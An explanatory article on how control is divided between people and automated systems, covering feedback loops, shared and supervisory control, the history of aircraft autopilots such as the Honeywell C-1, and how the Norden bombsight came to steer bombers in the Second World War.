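# How control of vehicles and weapons is divided between people and automated systems

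## What it means to divide control

People and automated systems share control of most modern vehicles and many weapons. Cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver steers. An autopilot follows the course an airliner's pilots have entered while they watch the instruments. As early as the Second World War, a bombsight could steer its bomber. Each of these tasks involves sensing what is going on, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting, and designers can assign each step to a person or a machine.

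Two disciplines study how the division works. Control engineering provides the mathematics of machines that correct their own errors. Human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, studies how people use equipment, including what happens to pilots and drivers when a machine takes over part of their work. The word "control" has several senses in this literature, and the engineer's is the narrowest.

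### The feedback loop

A driver keeping to a lane looks at the road, notices that the car has drifted left, and turns the wheel a little to the right. The car moves back, the driver looks again, and the next correction is smaller. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Introductory courses such as the University of Illinois' *Introduction to Control* present it in three steps: measure what the system is doing, compare that with what it should be doing, and act on the difference. It is a loop because each action changes the next measurement.

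The benefit shows up clearly in numbers. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, works through a cruise control for a car that gains 10 mph for each extra degree of throttle and loses 5 mph for each 1% of uphill slope. Suppose the driver wants 65 mph. A controller without feedback sets the throttle at 6.5 degrees, which gives 65 mph on the flat, and leaves it there. On a 1% slope the car slows to 60 mph and nothing in the system responds. A controller with feedback reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the gap between the desired and the actual speed. Write r for the desired speed, y for the actual speed, u for the throttle angle and w for the slope in per cent. For the car, y = 10u − 5w. For the controller, u = 10(r − y). Together they give:

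y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. A small drawback is that the car settles at about 64.4 mph on a level road, because this controller opens the throttle only while the car is below its set speed.

Multiplying the gap by a larger number (raising the "gain") shrinks the leftover error, but only up to a point. A car takes time to respond, so a controller that corrects too strongly overshoots, then corrects the overshoot, and can swing wider each time. A nervous driver who jerks the wheel at every small drift makes a car weave for much the same reason. A control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray compares the effect to a public-address system that squeals when someone turns the amplifier up too far. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the textbook's online companion, gives the usual remedy for the leftover error, which is to add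 a correction that grows for as long as the error lasts.

Human steering fits this scheme closely enough that researchers model drivers as controllers. *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator* (2018) calculates the steering adjustment a driver needs to make by subtracting the turning rate the driver perceives from the rate the driver wants, then multiplying the result by a gain. In another widely used model, the driver watches a near point on the road, about 6 m ahead, to keep the car centred, and a far point, 10 to 20 m ahead, to prepare for the coming bend. Without the far point, the driver would be steering as if in thick fog, able to see only the road immediately in front of the car, a comparison the Pearson chapter makes for feedback in general.

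Mai, Sears and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized two-point visual control model of human steering for accurate state estimation*, extended the two-point model to take more account of the driver's recent steering and the car's sideways motion. They fitted both versions to one person's 30-second drive in a simulator, then used them to predict the steering of nine people on a straight road. The extended version's errors were 85% smaller on average. On a curved track, they tested only the driver used for the fit, and the extended version accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in steering. These tests were narrow, but they suggest that a driver keeping to a lane behaves much like a feedback controller.

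A machine can also run the control loop without a driver. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents a controller that uses only camera images to keep a car in its lane through tight curves. It treats the bend of the road as a disturbance to cancel, much as cruise control treats a hill.

### Four jobs, two kinds of control

Measuring, comparing and acting are enough to describe what a thermostat does. Driving or flying can require a great deal of thinking between measuring and acting, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In keeping a car in its lane, either the person or the automated system can perform any of these functions.

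| Job | Driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Looks at the road | A camera records the lane markings |
| Interpreting | Judges that the car is drifting left | Software estimates the distance to the lane's centre |
| Deciding | Chooses to steer back | A program computes a steering angle |
| Acting | Turns the wheel | A motor turns the steering column |

Each job can be assigned separately to the person or the machine. A lane-departure warning system gathers and interprets information, and the driver decides and acts. In some cars, the driver decides to change lanes and requests the change with the indicator, and the car does the steering. Parasuraman and colleagues also treated each job as something that can be automated to different degrees. Sheridan had already helped devise a scale of ten numbered levels of automation in 1978.

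The four jobs fall into two groups, physical control and cognitive control. Physical control means moving the parts that change what a vehicle or weapon does, such as a steering wheel, an aircraft's control surfaces or a trigger. Cognitive control means working out what those movements should be, by perceiving, calculating and deciding. A driver who follows a navigation system's spoken directions has all of the physical control but has given up the choice of route, which is part of the cognitive control, so watching who steers is a poor way to tell who controls a car.

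Cognitive control can also pass between person and machine less obviously, as when a driver's steering both directs the car and gives it information that its sensors lack. Lane-keeping systems can misread ambiguous road markings that rarely trouble people. Mai and colleagues simulated a car whose camera could not distinguish the real lane centre from a false one 1.8 m away. Their program inferred which centre better explained the driver's steering, and with that help it located the car to within 0.25 m on average.

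Parasuraman and colleagues note at the start of their article that automation usually changes people's work rather than just reducing it, and can create new coordination work. A driver who switches on cruise control no longer works the accelerator, but now has to know whether the system is on, what speed it is holding and whether that speed still suits the road.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

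Two parties to a task can share control by combining their efforts at the same time, or trade control by taking turns. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces this distinction to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work on undersea robots.

In shared control, human and machine act on the same task at the same time. An everyday example is a lane-keeping aid that nudges the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), three torques (twisting forces) act on the wheel: the driver's, the guidance motor's, and the one that comes back from the front wheels through the steering. Their sum, working against the wheel's inertia and friction, determines how it moves. The driver can feel the motor's push and yield to it or resist it. Other systems combine the human and machine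 inputs in software, using a weighted average, and the driver may not feel the machine's input.

In traded control, the human and the machine take turns, and whichever is in charge does the whole task. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the driver presses a button to hand the machine the task of holding a speed and touches the brake to take it back.

In supervisory control, the human sets goals and watches while the machine carries out the task. For example, a driver on a motorway sets a speed and a following distance, then watches while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, in a study of people controlling a robot at a distance. The robot needed only enough independence to reach some goals by itself, and the human then gave it the next one.

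A text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six parts of supervising: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The motorway driver does all six on a small scale. The driver plans the trip, enters the speed, watches the road, wonders why the car is braking with nothing ahead, presses the accelerator, and remembers next time that the car does this under a certain bridge. Supervision and trading often occur in the same journey. In trading, the person and the machine take turns at control, and the person supervises during the machine's turn.

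These definitions are not universal. Abbink and colleagues found that engineers often used "shared control" without defining it, and that those who did define it disagreed, even as the term spread. A search of one engineering library returned 348 publications for 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. Whether control counts as shared can also depend on how broadly one defines the task. An early definition of Sheridan's covered any arrangement in which the human supervises some variables and directly controls others, so it included a driver who steers by hand with cruise control on. But if holding the speed counts as a separate task, the machine performs that task alone and control is not shared.

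Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which requires the human and machine to interact in the same cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. A lane-departure warning fails the test because it helps only with perception. A stability system that makes corrections too fast for any driver also fails, because the driver could not do that task alone. The test usefully separates shared control from advice, but it excludes some machines that clearly act alongside a driver.

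*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) describes a related choice between dividing work by time and dividing it by part. Dividing by time is trading, and its weakness is the burden of each handover. In dividing by part, the machine might hold an aircraft's height while the pilot steers left and right, which suits low flying over hilly ground. The pilot must still check the height, since an error there could be fatal. Abbink and colleagues prefer trading where the human will have ample time to get back into the task, and sharing where conditions can quickly change in ways the machine's designers did not foresee. They concede that solid evidence that sharing solves the problems of trading was lacking when they wrote.

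### Control, command and responsibility

In a driving lesson in a car with a second set of pedals, for example, the learner steers, brakes and chooses when to pull out, and so has both physical and cognitive control. The instructor has command, which means responsibility for the whole lesson and the right to decide who controls what. The instructor remains in command even while letting the learner drive for an hour without using the second set of pedals.

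A machine can also contain a rule, which engineers call arbitration, for settling who controls what. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) of robots that assist or rehabilitate patients, defines arbitration as determining "who controls what and when". Command still rests with people, because somebody chose the rule and somebody answers for the outcome when it works badly. Partly for that reason, Farhadi and colleagues want the human to lead the team. The human sets the objectives, makes the critical decisions and monitors the machine's performance, which keeps a person accountable without requiring that person to make every movement.

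A person can also have to answer for a result they don't control, an uncomfortable position that Hancock calls responsibility without authority. In his experiment, twelve pilots in a simulator kept an aircraft on a displayed path, watched a panel of lights and gauges for faults, and dealt with targets on the ground. Only the division of the targeting task varied. Sometimes the pilot did all of it. Sometimes the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. Sometimes the computer also released the weapon, while the pilot kept count of the targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

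Hancock expected the pilots to do best at their other two tasks under full automation, but to be under more strain because they would feel answerable for shots they did not control. The pilots did follow the path less accurately when they did all the targeting by hand than with either form of automation. But they responded to faults on the panel faster when they kept the final release than when the computer had it. This result counts against the idea that the more of a task people hand over, the more attention they have for everything else, though a simulator study of twelve volunteers cannot settle how air forces should arrange their weapons.

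*Automation*, part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation. Its rationale is that people cannot keep track of a system's state by watching passively, and that operators cannot exercise their responsibilities without active involvement.

### O'Mara's study of the bomber

Most of the work described so far considers one person using one machine. Raymond O'Mara's *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing* (2011), a doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines control across a whole aircraft. It studies the system that the United States Army Air Forces used for daylight bombing in the opening phase of their combined offensive with Britain against Germany. O'Mara describes that system as made up of trained people (pilot, navigator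 and bombardier), purpose-built machines (the Norden bombsight and an autopilot), and the doctrine that prescribed how to bomb. Each shaped the others. For instance, the machines influenced what it meant to be a bombardier, and the crews' experience with the system led to changes in the doctrine.

O'Mara treats shared control together with shared cognition, in which several people and devices do the perceiving and calculating behind an action. O'Mara argues that no person or machine in the bomber did a task alone. Flying, navigating and bombing each relied on several crew members and their instruments, both for the movements and for the thinking behind them. The argument is historical, covers one weapon system, and includes no measurements like Hancock's. It offers a way to describe any such system by identifying, for each task, who or what contributed to the thinking and who or what moved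 the controls.

The new machines gave crew members different amounts of control over flying the aircraft, and O'Mara finds that this created conflict over who controlled the system as a whole. The pilot's command resolved that conflict, rather than any device in the aircraft. The Army Air Forces had given the pilot command through its organisation and doctrine, and that command held even when another crew member's instrument was steering.

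## How an autopilot holds an aircraft steady

A bombardier's instrument could steer a bomber only because the bomber had an autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to keep an aircraft level and on its heading. Ailerons on the wings make the aircraft roll, elevators on the tail raise or lower the nose (pitch), and the rudder swings the nose left or right (yaw). The autopilot uses the same kind of feedback loop as cruise control, but it corrects these three motions instead of a single speed. In aviation's first decades, designers and pilots disagreed about whether an aircraft should steady itself.

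### Chauffeurs and airmen

An inherently stable aircraft returns to its original position after a gust without the pilot's help. In *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* (Invention & Technology, 1988), the engineer Walter Vincenti describes a long dispute over whether this was desirable. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the two camps "chauffeurs" and "airmen". The chauffeurs, most of them European, thought of the aeroplane as a winged car that only needed steering. They had worked mainly with unpiloted models, which must be stable to fly successfully. The airmen, among them Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers, had learned by riding gliders. They put control first and left much of the balancing to the pilot's skill.

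An aircraft that strongly resists gusts also resists its pilot's control inputs, much as training wheels steady a bicycle but make it harder to manoeuvre. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft was unstable in both pitch and roll, and its instability in roll was apparently largely deliberate. Pilots managed such aircraft well. After two years of flight tests, Frederick Norton and Eddie Allen reported in 1921 that pilots generally could not tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one, and were just as happy with the unstable one if its controls were light.

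By 1935 the profession agreed that aircraft should be stable, though not too stable. Vincenti attributes this change of view to new demands on pilots. Flights had become longer and more tiring, pilots had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio, and they flew more often in cloud.

Built-in stability did not make flying in cloud safe. *Flying Blind*, in Invention & Technology, explains that a stable aircraft left to itself in fog still wanders into a turn, drops its nose and gains speed. The pilot cannot feel the bank, because in a balanced turn "down" still seems to be towards the cockpit floor. The pilot notices only the rising speed and pulls back on the stick, which tightens the turn. Both pilot and autopilot need a reference that turning does not disturb to keep the wings level. A gyroscope provides one because it contains a spinning wheel, mounted on pivots, whose axis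 keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it.

### From Sperry's stabilizer to the A-2

Around 1912 Elmer Sperry, an American inventor who made gyroscopic compasses for warships, and his son Lawrence began adapting the gyroscope to steady an aircraft. According to HistoryNet, their device weighed 40 pounds and had four gyroscopes spinning at 7,000 revolutions a minute. Lawrence demonstrated it near Paris in June 1914 by flying past the judges with both hands in the air. On the next pass his mechanic climbed about 7 feet out along one wing. The aircraft banked briefly under his weight, then levelled itself.

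Elmer Sperry's 1914 patent application, *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, describes one version. Gyroscopes held a frame level. When the aircraft tilted relative to the frame, electrical contacts closed and engaged a clutch, which let a small windmill in the airstream move the ailerons or elevators. As a surface moved, a cord running from it to the contacts shifted them until the circuit opened again, so a larger tilt produced a larger correction. Sperry called this a "follow up" system. Without the cords, the windmill would have kept moving the surface further for as long as the tilt lasted.

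The design also included an override. A spring-loaded fan measured airspeed, and if the aircraft flew too slowly, the mechanism disconnected the stabilizer's hand lever and set the elevators for a smooth glide. The lever worked again once the speed recovered. Inserting a pin disabled the override.

The stabilizer corrected pitch and roll, but it could be slow, and the pilot still had to steer. Patrick Bellinger, the Navy lieutenant assigned to the trials, tended to grab the controls when the device seemed slow to respond. On one flight he waited too long to do so, and the aircraft flew into the water. The French tested the stabilizer during the First World War and, according to Invention & Technology, found that it was too heavy and hindered the rapid manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat.

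Interest in the idea revived in the late 1920s, when pilots had more to do and had to keep at it for longer. A new Sperry device, which became the Air Corps' A-1, used two gyroscopes to correct all three motions, including yaw, so it could hold a heading. TIME's *Aeronautics: Gyroscopic Stabilizer* reported that the device had guided a three-engined Ford through wind and fog for nearly 60 trial hours, with the pilot scarcely touching the controls except to take off and land. *Success in America*, a 1931 newspaper report, described an automatic pilot flying a bomber for hundreds of miles during Army manoeuvres while the human pilot handled observation and bombing. The device worked by moving the pilot's own controls. TIME's *Aeronautics: Iron Pilot* describes an airliner's stick and pedals shifting slightly by themselves while the pilot sits with his hands clasped behind his head.

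The A-1 autopilot could not take off or land, and its gyroscopes slowly drifted because their wheels were heavy and there was friction in the pivots. An autopilot that uses a tilted gyroscope as its reference will hold the aircraft at the same tilt. In the A-2, which the aviator Wiley Post used on his solo flight around the world in 1933, pendulums detected the drift and realigned the gyroscopes. The A-2 was still not accurate enough to hold a course for hours, but it suited a pilot who wanted a break of ten or fifteen minutes.

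These early autopilots had no electronics. Minneapolis-Honeywell's C-1, which American bombers carried from 1942–43, had an electronic amplifier. Such an amplifier can take signals from several instruments as well as the gyroscopes, which makes it easier to connect other controls to the autopilot.

### The path of a signal through the C-1

The C-1 had two gyroscopes. The National Museum of the USAF's *Honeywell C-1 Autopilot* places the flight gyro, which detected roll and pitch, near the aircraft's centre of gravity. The directional gyro, which detected yaw, sat in the bombsight's stabilizer, in the bombardier's compartment. The wartime manual for pilots of the B-17 heavy bomber, which Aviation of WWII reproduces, traces what happened when rough air pushed the aircraft off its heading:

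1. The directional gyro kept pointing the original way while the aircraft turned around it, and this relative movement shifted a panel to one side.
2. The panel moved the sliding contacts of two potentiometers, or "pots". A potentiometer is an electrical resistance with a contact that slides along it, so the voltage at the contact depends on its position. The voltage now indicated which way the aircraft had turned and how far.
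3. The amplifier strengthened the two signals and used them to switch relays.
4. The relays ran two electric motors, called servos, which pulled on the cables to the ailerons and rudder and turned the aircraft back.

Each servo contained another potentiometer, which measured how far the motor had moved the surface. When the movement matched the required correction, the signals cancelled and the motor stopped. This was an electrical version of the cords in Sperry's patent.

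When the nose dropped, the flight gyro moved one potentiometer, and one servo raised the elevators. A dropped wing required all three servos, because ailerons alone would roll the aircraft level without keeping the turn balanced or the nose up.

To turn, the pilot used a knob to set the direction and angle of bank, up to about 30 degrees. The knob's signal moved the ailerons and rudder. As the aircraft rolled, the flight gyro produced an opposing signal, which grew until it cancelled the knob's. The ailerons then returned to neutral with the aircraft still banked. In effect, the knob changed the bank angle at which the autopilot measured no error. A lock kept the directional gyro from steering the aircraft back during the turn. When the pilot returned the knob to zero, the aircraft levelled out on its new heading.

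A turn also upset the device that kept the flight gyro upright, because the apparent direction of gravity tilted with the aircraft, the same effect that misled pilots in fog. The C-1 therefore switched the device off during turns.

The C-1 autopilot held the nose at a set angle but did not measure height. Holding that angle keeps an aircraft at roughly the same height only while its speed, its weight and the air around it stay the same, so on a bombing run somebody had to watch the altitude and correct it by hand.

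### Teaching the machine what "level" means

A gyroscope can show that an aircraft has tilted, but somebody has to set the reference position from which the tilt is measured. With the C-1 autopilot, the pilot did this by first trimming the aircraft for steady flight. After take-off the pilot switched on the power and waited about ten minutes for the gyroscopes to reach speed. The pilot then adjusted the trim tabs, small surfaces that relieve the steady pressure on the main controls, until the instruments showed the aircraft flying straight and level at cruising speed. A bomber's crew got the best results by opening the bomb doors before trimming and flying at bombing speed and altitude, since each of these affects the trim.

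Next the pilot aligned the autopilot with the aircraft's controls, one at a time. Two small lights showed whether the autopilot's electrical neutral point matched the actual position of the ailerons. The pilot turned a "centering" knob until both lights went out, switched on the aileron servo, and then did the same for the rudder and the elevators.

Mistakes the pilot made when engaging the autopilot persisted. If one wing was low at that moment, the autopilot could keep it low and hold the rudder over to stop the aircraft from turning. The aircraft then flew straight, but slightly sideways.

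The manual also warned pilots, in capital letters, never to adjust the trim tabs with the autopilot engaged. The autopilot would counteract the tab, so the pilot would feel no change. When the pilot disengaged the autopilot, the tab would suddenly take effect, and the aircraft could react violently.

Two more knobs for each control determined how the C-1 responded to a deviation. Sensitivity set how far the aircraft could deviate before the servos acted, which the manual compares to a human pilot's reaction time. If Sensitivity was too high, the controls chattered, so the pilot turned the knob up until the chattering began and then back until it stopped. Ratio set how far the servos moved the control surface for a given deviation. If it was too low, the aircraft recovered slowly, and if it was too high, the aircraft "hunted", swinging from one side of its heading to the other.

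### Why too large a correction makes things worse

A simplified loop shows how hunting starts. Suppose an aircraft is 10 degrees off its heading and the autopilot corrects it in steps, each removing a fixed fraction k of the error that remains. If the error before a step is e, the error after it is

e − ke = (1 − k)e

A negative number means that the aircraft has swung past its heading to the other side.

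| Error in degrees | k = 0.5 | k = 1.8 | k = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one step | 5 | −8 | −11 |
| After two steps | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| After three steps | 1.25 | −5.12 | −13.31 |

At each correction, the autopilot turns the aircraft by k times its heading error. With k below 1, the aircraft approaches the target heading from one side. With k between 1 and 2, it overshoots each time, but by less and less. With k above 2, each correction leaves it further off, even though every correction is in the right direction.

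In the example, sensitivity can be a threshold below which the autopilot ignores errors. If the threshold is 2 degrees, the autopilot with k = 0.5 stops correcting after the third step, and the aircraft stays 1.25 degrees off.

A real autopilot acts continuously, and an aircraft overshoots because its momentum keeps it turning after the rudder has returned to neutral. The number k combines the effects of the Ratio knob, the aircraft's momentum and its airspeed. The same rudder movement has more effect in a faster airstream. If an aircraft sped up enough to make its controls one-sixth more effective, a k of 1.8 would become 2.1, and a swing that had been dying away would start to grow. The C-1 could not adjust for this itself, so the crew had to reset Ratio after any appreciable change of speed.

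Engineers had understood the danger for decades. Bissell recounts in *A History of Automatic Control* that Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Switzerland independently developed a mathematical test for it late in the nineteenth century. Crews still tuned the C-1 by trial. They raised Ratio until the aircraft over-corrected, then reduced it until recovery was quick but steady. A wartime training film catalogued by Britain's Imperial War Museums shows a maintenance man making the adjustment in flight.

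An autopilot can also use the speed of a deviation to correct it. The Aircraft Electronics Association (AEA) describes this as crucial to the early autopilots of both Sperry and Honeywell. In the C-1, a dashpot (a piston that resists fast movement more than slow movement) strengthened the first rudder correction when the nose was swinging quickly. A badly adjusted dashpot could itself make the aircraft wallow or fishtail.

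### The Formation Stick

A pilot flying close to other bombers must constantly make small corrections, so an autopilot that only holds a steady heading is of limited use. Making these corrections by hand was hard physical work on a heavy bomber. Some aircraft with the C-1 autopilot therefore had a Formation Stick, a small electrical control stick that let the pilot manoeuvre through the autopilot's servos with little effort. The pilot and copilot each had one, and a button transferred control between them. A selector had three settings besides "off".

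| Setting | What the stick did | When pilots used it |
|---|---|---|
| On servo boost | Commanded the servos directly, as if it were connected to the control cables | Tight formation, with constant manoeuvring |
| On | Worked like the turn knob, with control of pitch added | Flying alone or in loose formation |
| On elevator only | Controlled pitch and nothing else | Holding altitude on a bombing run |

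These settings were modes, because the same movement of the stick had different results in each. With the selector at "on", pushing the stick sideways commanded a bank, and the autopilot moved the controls as needed to reach and hold it. At "servo boost", the same push moved the ailerons, and the pilot had to judge when to stop. At "elevator only", the push had no effect. The aircraft had to be level before the pilot changed the setting.

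With servo boost, the pilot did all the perceiving and deciding while the motors supplied the force, an unusual division of work for its time. Later "fly-by-wire" aircraft also send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces as electrical signals. The bomber still had its ordinary cables, and a switch on each control wheel released all three servos at once.

### The autopilot as an extension of the pilot

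The autopilot could be called an extension of the pilot. The description fits servo boost well, because there the machine added strength but no judgment. It is also defensible in ordinary use, because the pilot defined level, chose the heading and set how sharply the autopilot responded. The servos were weak enough for the pilot to overpower in an emergency. The C-1 did not choose where to fly and, left alone, would have held the same heading until the fuel ran out.

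But the C-1 also took over some of the pilot's thinking, which fits O'Mara's account of a bomber whose crew and machines shared both thinking and movement. It continuously detected deviations and calculated corrections, and it began correcting before a pilot would have noticed anything wrong. The pilot no longer decided on each movement of the ailerons and might not know why they had moved. The warning about trim tabs is the clearest evidence that the autopilot was not merely an extension of the pilot, since it describes a case in which the two worked against each other without the pilot feeling it.

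The C-1 autopilot followed the settings of whichever crew member was using it, who was not always the pilot. The bombardier, whose compartment held the directional gyro, helped to engage the system and could steer through it. Some aircraft also had a remote turn control at the bombardier's or navigator's station. The knob that transferred the turn control to another station was on the pilot's panel, so the pilot decided when someone else could use it.

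## How a weapon sight came to steer the aircraft

An unguided bomb starts its fall with the speed and direction of the aircraft that drops it, so to aim it the crew has to fly the aircraft to the right place on the right path. Near the end of a high-flying bomber's approach, the target was too far below the nose for the pilot to see. The bombardier could see it through the bombsight's telescope but could not turn the aircraft, because the pilot had the controls.

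The National Museum of the USAF's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* lists three problems that a bombsight had to solve: calculating the release point, keeping its telescope steady in rough air, and getting small course corrections to the pilot. Crews found the last very difficult even in training, with an intercom, and combat made it harder.

### Reins, lights and a needle

In one early arrangement, the bombardier held reins tied to the pilot and tugged on the side towards which the aircraft should turn. The bombardier aimed and calculated, using a simple sight and tables, and the pilot steered. Signal lights in the cockpit later replaced the reins. They could show the pilot which way to turn but not how far, and the division of work stayed the same.

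The pilot direction indicator, or PDI, was a needle on the pilot's instrument panel. In *The bombsight war*, Searle (1989) describes bombardiers pressing buttons to move the needle left or right as they tracked the target. In later versions, the bombsight moved the needle as the bombardier adjusted the telescope, so the sight did part of the calculation. The pilot still did all the steering and had to hold the exact height and airspeed that the bombardier had chosen for the run.

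This arrangement joined two feedback loops, each of which could upset the other. The bombardier watched the gap between crosshair and target and corrected it with the sight, while the pilot watched the gap between the needle and its centre mark and corrected it with the controls. If the pilot let the height or speed wander, the target drifted in the telescope. If the bombardier tracked unsteadily, the needle wavered and the pilot flew badly. The aircraft also took time to respond, which tempted an impatient bombardier to over-correct. Searle writes that accurate bombing took an expert pilot and an expert bombardier working in harmony, and that such pairs were the exception in combat.

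### The autopilot takes the pilot's place in the loop

Carl Norden, an engineer who had worked on gyroscopic ship stabilizers for Sperry's company, began studying bombing for the US Navy in 1921. His firm delivered a prototype of its best-known bombsight, the Mark XV, in 1931. The Stabilized Bombing Approach Equipment, an autopilot that took its steering commands from the sight, followed in 1935. While the bombardier aimed, the sight calculated corrections and the autopilot made them, so the pilot no longer had to read them from a needle and steer by hand.

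Navy tests found bombing 30–40% more accurate with the new equipment. Searle, however, judges that it controlled an aircraft no better than an ordinary commercial autopilot. The equipment's dashpots stopped the aircraft from oscillating, but they also slowed its response to gusts and to the sight's commands. Both assessments could be right, since even a sluggish autopilot may steer better than a pilot following a needle by hand. Searle's article is also largely an argument for Sperry's rival equipment.

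That equipment consisted of the S-1 bombsight and the A-5 autopilot. The A-5 responded to the speed and acceleration of a deviation as well as its size, so it could react quickly without overshooting. The pilot handed over control of the aircraft at the start of the bombing run, and the bombardier flew it by keeping the sight on the target. In June 1941 the Army Air Corps decided that all its future bombers should have the A-5, with fittings for either company's sight.

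Norden's company was reluctant to work with Sperry, so in January 1942 the Air Corps ordered an autopilot from Honeywell. This autopilot, the C-1, combined gyroscopes based on Norden's equipment with electronic circuits and servos from Sperry's. The directional gyro in the bombsight's stabilizer, which steadied the telescope, now also gave the autopilot its heading. When the bombardier turned the course knobs on the sight, the autopilot received a new heading and turned the aircraft to it.

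| Link | Who aimed | Who calculated | Who steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reins or signal lights | Bombardier | Bombardier, with a simple sight and tables | Pilot |
| Direction indicator | Bombardier | Bombardier and, increasingly, the sight | Pilot, following the needle |
| Norden's 1935 equipment | Bombardier | Sight | Norden's autopilot |
| Norden sight with the C-1 | Bombardier | Sight | C-1, at the bombardier's command |

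The last two rows describe steering left and right only. Somebody in the cockpit still had to hold the bombing altitude and speed.

### Where to release a bomb

The calculation is simplest without air resistance. Suppose a bomber flies level at a height H of 20,000 feet, with a speed over the ground V of 300 feet per second (about 205 mph). Gravity, g, accelerates the bomb at 32.2 feet per second every second. The time of fall t is

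t = √(2H/g) = √(40,000/32.2) ≈ 35.2 seconds

During that time the bomb keeps moving forward at 300 feet per second, so the bomber has to release it short of the target by a distance

R = Vt ≈ 10,600 feet

That is about two miles. From the bomber at that moment, the target is about 28 degrees forward of straight down, because the tangent of the angle is R/H, or 0.53.

A bombsight measures this angle from the vertical, so any error in the vertical causes an equal error in the angle. If the sight's vertical is off by one degree, the bomber releases at 27 or 29 degrees instead of 28, and the bomb lands about 450 feet from the target. The same tilt would shift the aim of a telescope pointing straight down by only about 350 feet.

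A small difference in height has little effect on where a bomb lands. A bomb dropped from 20,200 feet instead of 20,000 falls for about 0.18 seconds longer and travels about 50 feet further.

The hardest quantity to obtain was ground speed, which depends on the wind. Haywood Hansell, who had commanded a wing of American bombers in England, put the winter wind on bombing runs at 80 to 120 mph (Assistant Chief of Staff, Intelligence, *Interview with Brigadier General H. S. Hansell*, 1943). A tailwind of 100 mph would move the release point in the example from two miles before the target to about three.

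The Norden sight avoided having to measure ground speed separately. As the bomber approaches, the tangent of the angle to the target shrinks at a steady rate, V/H, which is 0.015 per second in the example. If the sight knows that rate, it can multiply it by the time of fall:

0.015 × 35.2 ≈ 0.53

The result is the tangent of the release angle. The bombardier looked up the time of fall in tables and set it in advance, then found the rate by making the telescope keep pace with the target. This rate already accounted for any headwind or tailwind, because the wind affected how quickly the target approached.

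Air resistance makes the bomb lag behind the aircraft by a distance called trail, so the release has to come later than the simple calculation gives. In a crosswind, the aircraft points partly into the wind to keep to its path. The bomb lags in the direction opposite to the nose and lands downwind of the path, so the aircraft has to pass slightly upwind of the target. The bombardier set the trail from tables too.

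### The bomb run

A bombing run started at the "initial point", three to four minutes' flying from the target according to the Assistant Chief of Staff, Intelligence. There the formation turned towards the target and the bombardier began four tasks.

1. **Level the gyroscope.** The vertical gyroscope held the telescope steady, but the bombardier had to set it upright by hand, using two bubbles like those in a carpenter's level.
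2. **Cancel the drift.** If the target slid sideways from the crosshair, the bombardier turned the course knobs. The autopilot turned the aircraft, and the bombardier repeated the correction until the sideways movement stopped.
3. **Match the target's motion.** A motor swept the telescope's line of sight backwards as the aircraft advanced. The bombardier adjusted the motor's rate until the crosshair stayed on the target, which gave the sight the rate it needed.
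4. **Release.** The sight compared the current angle to the target with the calculated release angle. When the two matched, it closed an electrical contact and the bombs fell.

The bombardier's work demanded dexterity. Searle notes that the Norden's course and range knobs were both on the right-hand side, which made it almost impossible to adjust them together with two hands. Levelling the gyroscope was tricky in rough air and took up a significant part of the run. A severe bump could also push the gyroscope against its stops and tumble it, which ruined the run. Sperry's sight had controls on both sides, and its gyroscope found the vertical by itself, which automated levelling, one of the bombardier's four tasks.

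By the end of a good run, the bombardier had little left to correct and mainly watched for the crosshair to slip. The sight did the trigonometry and calculated when to release the bombs, since a delay of half a second would have moved the point of impact 150 feet. But the sight could not recognise a target and tracked whatever point on the ground the bombardier had chosen. If the bombardier mistook one factory for another, the sight would have calculated the release for the wrong factory just as precisely.

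Straight, steady flight helped the enemy as well. Hansell described German fighters flying alongside a formation and attacking occasionally until the bombers opened their bomb doors at the initial point. The fighters took this as their signal to attack with full determination. The open doors also blocked some of the fire from the guns underneath. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, one purpose of the automatic pilot was to minimize the effect of flak (anti-aircraft fire) and fighters on the run. A pilot under fire could flinch or swerve at the worst moment, and many pilots had been trained hastily.

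### The lever that allowed a release

The sight released the bombs automatically only if the bombardier had first set a lever. If the lever was not set, the bombs stayed in the aircraft even when the sight had completed its calculation and reached the release angle. By setting the lever, the bombardier consented to the release but left its exact timing to the sight.

Everly Crouser, an American bombardier, refused to use the lever when French civilians were below. The sight could not account for them because it worked from angles, rates, a time of fall and a trail setting, all of which could be correct on a run that a bombardier thought it wrong to finish. Modern rules on the use of force try to protect this kind of judgment, although Crouser exercised it through part of the sight's ordinary release mechanism.

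The lever left the bombardier only a short time to reconsider, because nobody could recall a bomb during its 35-second fall. Its value also depended on what the bombardier could see and recognise from four miles up. Once American groups began to drop their bombs together on a signal from the leading aircraft, most bombardiers no longer aimed their own bombs. Each could still hold back one aircraft's bombs, but the lead bombardier chose where the group's bombs would fall.

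### What the accuracy figures can show

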